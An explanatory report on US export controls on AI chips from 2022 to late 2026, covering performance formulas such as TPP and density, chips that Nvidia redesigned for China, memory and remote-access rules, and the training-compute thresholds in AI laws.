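The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, 4 percent above the processing limit. Its transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second was exactly at the other limit. The two limits roughly matched the specifications of a chip that had been on sale for two years.

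The transfer limit made technical sense because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips idle. Slow networks had limited clusters in the 1990s, and officials were in effect using the transfer limit to keep connections slow for Chinese buyers. They probably also wanted to avoid restricting gaming graphics cards, which calculate quickly but lack fast connections.

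BIS dealt with aggregation in a separate part of the rule, which defined a supercomputer as a system with 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is a thousand teraflops.) Exporters needed a licence even for many weaker chips if they knew the buyer would use them in such a machine in China. BIS expected only five extra licence applications a year from this and related parts of the rule.

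### The A800 and H800

The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below only one. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with the transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, an H100 with the rate cut from 900 to 400. Nvidia had to make the cuts permanent because the rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600. Both chips kept their full speed for AI arithmetic.

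The H800 scored about 15,800 on the processing measure, more than three times the A100's score. For about seven months in 2023, Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence, even though it needed one to sell the slower A100 there.

The slower connections did reduce performance. The loss depends on how often the chips have to exchange results and on how well they are programmed. Programmers can hide part of the delay by having a chip send one set of results while it calculates the next, and AI companies employ people who are very good at this.

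### The rewrite of October 2023

BIS replaced the rule a year later, writing that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It did not name the A800 or the H800, but the description fits them. The new rule took general effect on 17 November 2023. The government had already told Nvidia on 23 October to stop exporting the H800 at once, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours tighter controls. By then the original pair of limits had lasted a year and two days.

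The new entry has no transfer limit. (In its reply to a public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the entry contains no such number. A much lower one, 150 gigabytes per second, remains in a separate entry for weaker chips.) BIS also gave the processing measure a new name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tighter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula contains a 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

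Companies had complained that "operation" was undefined. The old wording also based the bit length on the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products as 32-bit numbers, so a literal reading would have doubled their scores, contrary to BIS's own example. The new definition bases the bit length only on the inputs to the multiplication.

The second measure was new:

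Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only processing dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. A maker therefore can't lower the density by attaching a large, cheap piece of older silicon.

BIS then set two tiers of limits:

| Tier | A chip belongs to it if either condition holds |
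|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92 |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Exporters to China still faced a presumption of refusal for upper-tier data-centre chips. For lower-tier chips, they could notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether they needed a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

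Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside the entry unless their TPP is 4,800 or more, and even then the exporter can use the notification procedure. This exempts most gaming hardware, but two chips with the same performance figures can fall under different rules because of how their makers market them. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines advise against this kind of distinction.

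### Why density was necessary

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with many small ones. If a company split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.0, and all three would fall into the upper tier.

Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are not controlled, whatever their density. If the company divided the A100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall below this limit. The H100 is denser, and the company would have to divide it into ten. This would be awkward, because ten small chips need ten packages and many more connections than one large chip, but the formula does not prevent it.

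The limits work differently for large chips because current factory equipment can't print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres. A die of that size with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 at which the lower tier begins. A data-centre chip with one such die therefore has a practical ceiling just below a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia's engineers and anyone else who read the rule could work this out.

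### The chips under both versions

For the A100, 312 trillion operations per second correspond to 156 MacTOPS, and the remaining steps are short:

- **A100 and A800:** TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The die measures 826 square millimetres, so the density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0.
- **H100 and H800:** TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the density is 19.4.
- **H20:** TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. On a die the size of the H100's, the density is 2.9.

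| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes, upper tier |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes, upper tier |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes, upper tier |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes, upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The transfer rates are for Nvidia's own chip-to-chip links only. Including the chips' ordinary connections to the rest of the computer would add 64 or 128 gigabytes per second without changing any of the results.

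Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the rule was rewritten. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. It also meets the density limit if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres. The H20 is widely understood to use the H100's die with much of the processing capacity switched off. A maker can therefore get under the density limit by switching off part of a working die. IFP cites an analysis of the H20 from 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took general effect.

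The H20 is rated at 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. But BIS had dropped the transfer limit, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full transfer rate of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the H800. Nvidia could also use very fast memory, because neither version of the rule limited memory speed, and the 2022 transfer limit had expressly excluded memory.

### Why memory speed matters for answers

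People use AI chips both to train models and to run them afterwards (inference). A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. If the chip is producing a single answer, it does very little arithmetic with each parameter, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

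A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes and requires about 140 billion operations per token. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second from memory and the H100 reads 3.35.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the parameters once | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for one answer | 57 | 48 |
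| Answers at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck | 37 | 295 |

The H20 is 19 percent faster for a single answer, close to the 20 percent that IFP gives for inference in general. The last row shows why the general claim is too strong. A company that serves many customers can read the parameters once and use them for a whole batch of answers. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 answers, and the H100 at almost 300. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation from memory. The H20 is also slower at reading a long question, because that step is mostly arithmetic.

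Still, a chip with 15 percent of the H100's TPP could match or beat it at inference, a commercially important task. BIS had written its limits mainly with training in mind, but during 2024 inference also became part of developing the best models. Companies used existing models to write training material for new ones, and they trained "reasoning" models by having them produce huge numbers of trial answers. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 also produced long chains of reasoning before each answer. TPP therefore became a less complete measure of a chip's usefulness.

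### The memory limits of December 2024

BIS next restricted memory itself. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, and makers place the stacks right beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justified the new limit by the memory capacity and speed that advanced AI models need. The limit uses another density:

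Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence if its bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An exception allows some sales below 3.3, under conditions meant to prevent diversion. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers 819 gigabytes per second from an area of about 120 square millimetres, for a density of nearly 7. All HBM in production at the time was above 2, so the limit separated HBM from ordinary memory but did not distinguish faster HBM from slower HBM. The limit should go out of date slowly, because new generations of HBM move further above it.

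The limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covered memory sold separately but not stacks already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its HBM attached. The main target was Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which needed foreign HBM for their own processors. IFP reports that news of the plan leaked almost six months before the rule, and that Huawei bought a year's supply in the meantime. Companies had to comply with the limit from 31 December 2024.

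The same rule replaced a definition that new designs had made outdated. Since 2022 BIS had restricted sales to Chinese factories that made advanced memory, which it identified by a half-pitch (half the spacing of the repeated lines on a die) of 18 nanometres or less. Factories could fit in far more memory without shrinking the half-pitch to 18 nanometres, by making each cell more compact or by stacking dies. BIS therefore defined advanced memory by its cell area (below 0.0019 square micrometres) or its density (above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre). The new definition contained a mistake, and BIS then explained that exporters should measure density in gigabytes, which are eight times as large as gigabits.

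### What Chinese developers did with the chips

The H800 is the clearest case of a chip maker getting around a limit. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it appeared in December 2024, in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. The H800 matched the H100's speed for AI arithmetic, and DeepSeek could use software to make up for much of what the chip lacked. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes setting aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip, or 15 percent, to manage data exchange, although the company would have needed some of those blocks for the same job on H100s.

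The H20 imposed a much larger handicap. Matching the peak processing of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. At the average price of $12,000 that IFP assumes, they would cost $164 million, excluding buildings and electricity. A large Chinese internet company can afford that, but a small laboratory probably can't. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that the limits hurt DeepSeek, because a chief executive has little reason to exaggerate his company's weakness in public, though he may have hoped to influence policy.

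Nobody knows how much further Chinese developers would have got with unrestricted H100s. Their results also don't show what developers could do with only legally sold chips, because Chinese companies had stocks of A100s from before the limits and smugglers brought in more.

The evidence that companies trained large models on the H20 is weaker. The Chinese company Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention H20s, but they cover only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. IFP argues that Tencent probably did the main training on H20s too, and that it must have broken the supercomputer rule to finish in a reasonable time. IFP calculates that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s reaches the rule's threshold of 200 petaflops and would have needed four to nine months to train the model.

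That calculation depends on which speed counts as 32-bit. IFP used 74 teraflops, the H20's speed in a format that rounds 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H20 reaches 44 teraflops, so a cluster within the limit could contain about 4,500 chips and finish the same training in roughly two to five months. Tencent may well have built something larger, but the training time doesn't prove it. A rule about the finished machine also depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans, and chips can move between buildings after delivery.

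By early 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, about 1.3 million chips at IFP's price. Measured by TPP, the order was equal to about 200,000 H100s, the number in Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. IFP calls the order more than six times the size of Colossus, which is true only of the number of chips.

Both readings of the rules fit this order. The 2023 limits had made Chinese buyers pay for more than six times as many chips to get the same processing performance, and Huawei could not yet make enough chips to supply them instead. But three companies were still about to buy as much processing performance as the world's largest AI cluster had, in chips that were each below every limit and well suited to running trained models. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

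## AI chip limits in 2025 and 2026

Most chip designers pay a factory, called a foundry, to make their chips. The foundry works from the layout of the circuits and may not know how fast the finished chip will be. In 2024 analysts found dies made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in AI processors from Huawei, which was not allowed to buy those dies. Another Chinese company had reportedly ordered them. BIS responded in January 2025 with a limit that a foundry can check itself.

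### Counting transistors

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any processor made with advanced methods was an AI chip in the upper tier of control. A foundry could set the presumption aside if the chip's designer was on an approved list or had applied to join it. Otherwise, it could do so only if the finished chip contained fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry or an approved company packaged it outside China. The foundry estimated the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre.

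BIS has announced years in advance that the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory will rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Transistor count is a rough proxy for TPP. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. A chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,800 at the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors, and about 5,900 at the H100's. Ordinary products were also close to the 30-billion-transistor limit from the start. Apple's M4, which went into tablets in 2024, has 28 billion.

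In November 2026 BIS removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining options depend on where the designer and its ultimate parent company are based. Who ordered the chip therefore matters more than it did before, though the numerical limit still matters.

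### The H20 licence and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, even though the chip was below every published limit. The H20's memory bandwidth made it so useful for running models, and the new requirement also covered any chip that matched that bandwidth, the bandwidth of the H20's connections to other chips, or a combination of the two.

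The new limits came late. The research company SemiAnalysis had reported in January that companies had legally shipped over a million AI chips designed to comply with the rules on sales to China. These included Nvidia's H20, AMD's MI308X and two versions of Intel's Gaudi.

The government did not publish the new figures. The limit on memory bandwidth was reportedly 1,400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia soon had a new chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a bandwidth of 1,398. A company can still design to a limit that isn't in the official rules, because the government has to tell the company what the limit is.

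In July 2025 the US government promised to grant licences for the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Neither the chip nor the evidence about what it could do had changed. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

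### Two limits on one measure

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January.

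Exporters still need a licence for a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but officials now decide case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. If a chip reaches either limit, they still presume that they will refuse. The government therefore uses TPP both to identify the sales it wants to review and, at a level more than four times as high, to identify those it expects to stop.

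The rule names the two products that it was written for:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 |
| *Upper limit* | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The MI325X is 0.4 percent below the TPP limit. Any limit between 21,000 and 36,000 would have separated these three chips in the same way, so the exact figure is weak evidence of where the danger begins.

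*U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25 percent tariff that took effect on the same day and covers chips with similar but not identical specifications. It applies to two sets of ranges, each of which fits a particular chip. A TPP from 14,000 to 17,500 with a bandwidth from 4,500 to 5,000 fits the H200, and a TPP from 20,800 to 21,100 with a bandwidth from 5,800 to 6,200 fits the MI325X. Every shipment to China must first be tested in an American laboratory, so chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on the way and presumably incur the tariff, which is how the government gets its 25 percent.

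The tests also make it harder to sell a chip that is faster than its data sheet lists. The laboratory must be independent of everyone involved in the sale and may test a sample from each shipment.

BIS also tried to stop companies from designing new chips to fit the limit. A chip qualifies only if it was on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota is zero. Tom's Hardware points out that this also hurts smaller chip companies, which have few American customers.

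These conditions protect against another chip like the H20 better than any numerical limit would. But they also make the rule likely to go out of date quickly, because no new chip can qualify and Nvidia will eventually stop making the H200. After that, unless the government revises the rule, the limit of 21,000 will apply to hardly anything that a company still wants to sell.

The lower limit is going out of date in a more familiar way, as consumer products overtake it. It has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since October 2022. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, and the version for China has 4,750.

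### How many H200s China could buy

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calculated that the quota would let China buy almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, more than twice CNAS's figure for Chinese supply. Together, those chips would have four and a half times the processing performance of Colossus, the largest AI cluster of early 2025. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to IFP.

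IFP also argued that American customers would lose more computing power from the sales than China gained. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, and makers of this memory could not keep up with demand. IFP estimated that every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing performance of those H200s. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that memory makers can't increase production at all. An exporter must also certify that its sales to China won't delay any American order. Companies could export very little if they and officials took this requirement seriously while memory was scarce.

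The Chinese government may limit H200 sales more than the US government does. Flanagan and colleagues report that China told companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that a company selling computing time over a network is not exporting anything. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore offer Chinese customers the use of chips that required a licence to ship to China. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis found that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had unrestricted access to such chips through cloud companies. It also counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres under construction in Malaysia alone.

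Some Chinese companies bought the chips for use abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces this to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies needed a licence. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by investingLive (2026), thought these branches had very likely bought large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The branches could keep using the chips they already had.

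The law may never have allowed those sales. Before the announcement, Flanagan and colleagues wrote that the administration was still enforcing a separate licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad. If they are right, a year of sales depended on confusion about which parts of an abandoned rule still applied, and changing a performance limit would not have prevented the confusion.

Oddly, the January rule had also been stricter on Chinese companies abroad than in China. Officials would review an application to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai case by case, but would apply a presumption of denial if the same company wanted them in Kuala Lumpur.

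### Twelve million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order requires. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips remotely and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

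A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPPs. If a data centre starts to serve such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide applications case by case.

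The table shows how many chips add up to the limit. The figure for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, uses the company's announced training speed.

| Chip | Introduced | TPP | Chips within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin | 2026 | About 140,000 | About 85 |

Total processing performance (TPP) rose 28-fold in the six years from Nvidia's A100 chip to Rubin, doubling every 15 months. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, and one rack has a TPP of about 10 million. A data centre can therefore rent one current rack to a Chinese customer without a licence, but not two. A single next-generation rack will probably exceed the limit.

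A data centre can't get around a limit on its total computing power by replacing one large chip with ten small ones, as it could with a limit per chip. But the limit shrinks relative to what other customers consider normal, and officials will probably hear the same complaints they heard about computers in the 1990s.

The 758 H100s that fit under the 12 million limit need about one megawatt of electricity, a tiny fraction of the capacity under construction in Malaysia. But the limit may still be too high to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips, as BIS wants. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with a total TPP of 32 million, only 2.7 times the limit. A customer just below the limit could have done the same training in about five months instead of two. The best models of 2026 took far more computing than V3, so the limit is a real obstacle to matching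 those. It won't stop a patient customer from training the kind of model that was impressive two years earlier, and better training methods will reduce the time this takes.

TPP is also a measure of speed, so it doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below 12 million TPP, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the first gets about 160 times as much computing.

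### Linked data centres

Because an operator could easily divide a large customer's work among several buildings, BIS also applies the limit to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system, even if the only link is digital. This is the opposite of the approach in the 1990s computer limits, which exempted machines joined by an ordinary network.

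The definition works best for training a single large model, which needs fast links between sites. Other work, such as running a chatbot or having existing models write training material, is easier to split across unconnected data centres. A company with five such centres, each providing 11 million TPP, would have 55 million TPP in total, but no centre would reach the limit.

On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Operators can have honest reasons for separating it, but doing so is also the first step towards staying below the limit.

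Two other parts of the rule depend on the buyer's location and business, not on the amount of computing. BIS thinks Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", so exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS also exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Chips used to recommend videos on a social network can usually also train a language model, so officials will have to find out how customers actually use them.

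### From machines to totals

The control lists set performance limits for computers until 2021, and the American rules set them for individual chips from 2022. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set totals for whole countries. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the quota for most countries as 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 advanced chips. The government never enforced the quota, and the November rule repealed it along with an entry for AI models. But two limits again use totals. The H200 quota applies to the total TPP sold to China, and the 12 million limit applies to the total TPP that a data centre provides.

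A limit on the total computing power a customer can use follows the danger more closely than a limit on each chip. A single H100 is not much of a threat, and the number of chips a developer can use at once determines what it can train. But the total isn't on a data sheet, so the exporter has to know who will rent the chips, who owns that customer, how much computing power the same data centre provides to other Chinese customers, and whether the data centre shares work with another site. A customer in Singapore may belong to a company in Hangzhou through several layers of ownership.

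ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the case was still open when the November rule came out.

### Huawei as foreign supply

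The usefulness of the American limits also depends on what Chinese factories can supply. A chip-by-chip comparison, like the Stanford study's 1995 comparison of computers, gives mixed results.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began selling in quantity in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,500. That is well above 4,800, so the lower limit no longer separates what China can make from what it can't. The H200 is about a quarter faster than the 910C and has one and a half times the memory bandwidth. Huawei's plans from September 2025 suggest that it will take a while to catch up. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has a TPP of about 8,000 based on its announced speed, which is less than the 910C's. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, has a TPP of about 16,000 on the same basis, which would match the processing performance of the H200, an American chip from 2024.

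Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips and performs about 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. CloudMatrix uses roughly four times as much electricity as the Nvidia rack, which matters less in China than elsewhere.

Huawei's bigger problem is the number of chips it can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates were higher, and an official who defends the controls has a reason to choose a low figure. But even if all 200,000 were 910Cs, they would equal about 160,000 H200s, less than a fifth of what the January quota would allow. CNAS adds that Chinese AI companies say the shortage of chips is their main obstacle.

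In the 1990s, foreign availability depended mostly on whether a comparable machine was on the market, since a laboratory might need only one. An AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips. Huawei can already offer a chip that is comparable for many purposes, but it can't supply enough of them, so American limits still reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. This will remain true as long as Chinese factories are short of capacity and memory, a shortage that neither TPP limit measures.

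### Where the limits should be

Supporters of the H200 sales think that American chips will keep Chinese developers on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. The Chinese government seems to agree, since it is keeping the H200 out. This makes the argument plausible, but it is little use as a reason to raise the limit, because the chips can't create dependence if China doesn't import them. CNAS and IFP are more convincing when they argue that, if China did import several hundred thousand H200s, the chips would add far more computing power than they displaced, because Chinese production is so limited.

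Most proposals in Congress would tighten the rules. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. ABC News reports that senators have proposed to let Congress review licences for advanced chips, to have the Commerce Department track where the chips go, and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chip makers. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would declare that the United States should continue to update its controls.

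Some proposals would write performance limits into law. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which gave American buyers priority for advanced chips and defined those chips by their TPP and memory bandwidth. Congress left it out of the final defence act that December, although the January rule included the idea of serving American buyers first. Limits written into law can remain there after they go out of date. The computer provisions of the 1998 act still referred to the old measure 17 years after officials had replaced it. TPP was less than three years old when BIS had to add a limit on memory bandwidth alongside it.

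The November limit is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to include the threshold and how to add up sites. China may also affect the outcome. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

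## Limits on the computing used to train AI models

The 12 million TPP limit on rented chips measures speed. Several laws instead count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one model. The two kinds of limit are easy to compare. If a Chinese customer rented 758 H100s, the most a data centre can provide without a licence, it would need about a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the figure in several American rules. (This assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed.)

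### How to calculate training compute

During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and a program then adjusts the parameters to make the prediction better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule behind the short-lived worldwide licensing system, shows how to count the operations. To make a prediction, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

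Training compute = 6 × N × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations, almost four times the EU threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N includes only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but training it took less than a tenth as much computing, which is well below the EU threshold.

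Developers can also estimate the computing used from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, uses both of the EU's counting methods. In one stage, 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips ran for about three hours at an assumed 30 percent of peak speed, performing 1.15 × 10²⁰ operations. All the stages for the largest model add up to 4.6 × 10²³ operations. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10²³, so the developer could tell that the model was below the threshold without an exact figure.

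### Why lawmakers chose it

A developer decides how much computing to use before training starts, so a legal limit on computing can apply before the model is finished and can be tested. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its computing threshold.

Training with more compute also costs more, because it takes more chips and electricity. A high compute threshold therefore exempts small companies and universities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as a main argument for measuring training compute, since only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

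Models trained with more computing tend to perform better. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, but added that the relationship holds for a fixed model architecture. This relationship changes over time mainly because developers keep changing their architectures and methods.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
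| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Safety information and incident reports | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US export list entry 4E091 (2025) | 10²⁶ | A licence to export the model's weights | Removed in November 2026 |

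The executive order also set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. None of the other rules set a lower threshold for a particular danger.

In the EU, the extra duties listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Crossing 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can put a model below that limit in the same category.

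California's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Both thresholds date from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU threshold was about half of GPT-4's total, and the American threshold was almost five times that total. Lawmakers seem to have chosen round numbers on either side of the leading model, much as BIS had set its first chip limits around the A100.

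### How many models exceed them

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Only two exceed 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. The list includes no releases after mid-2025, so the true counts are now higher. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest training run it knows of.

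These counts are rough because most leading companies keep the details secret. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it found another 22 models that might be above 10²⁵. It estimated some models' training compute from their test scores. When it tried this on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. In its wider database, Epoch treats a "speculative" figure as accurate only within a factor of 30, which is more than the gap between the European and American thresholds.

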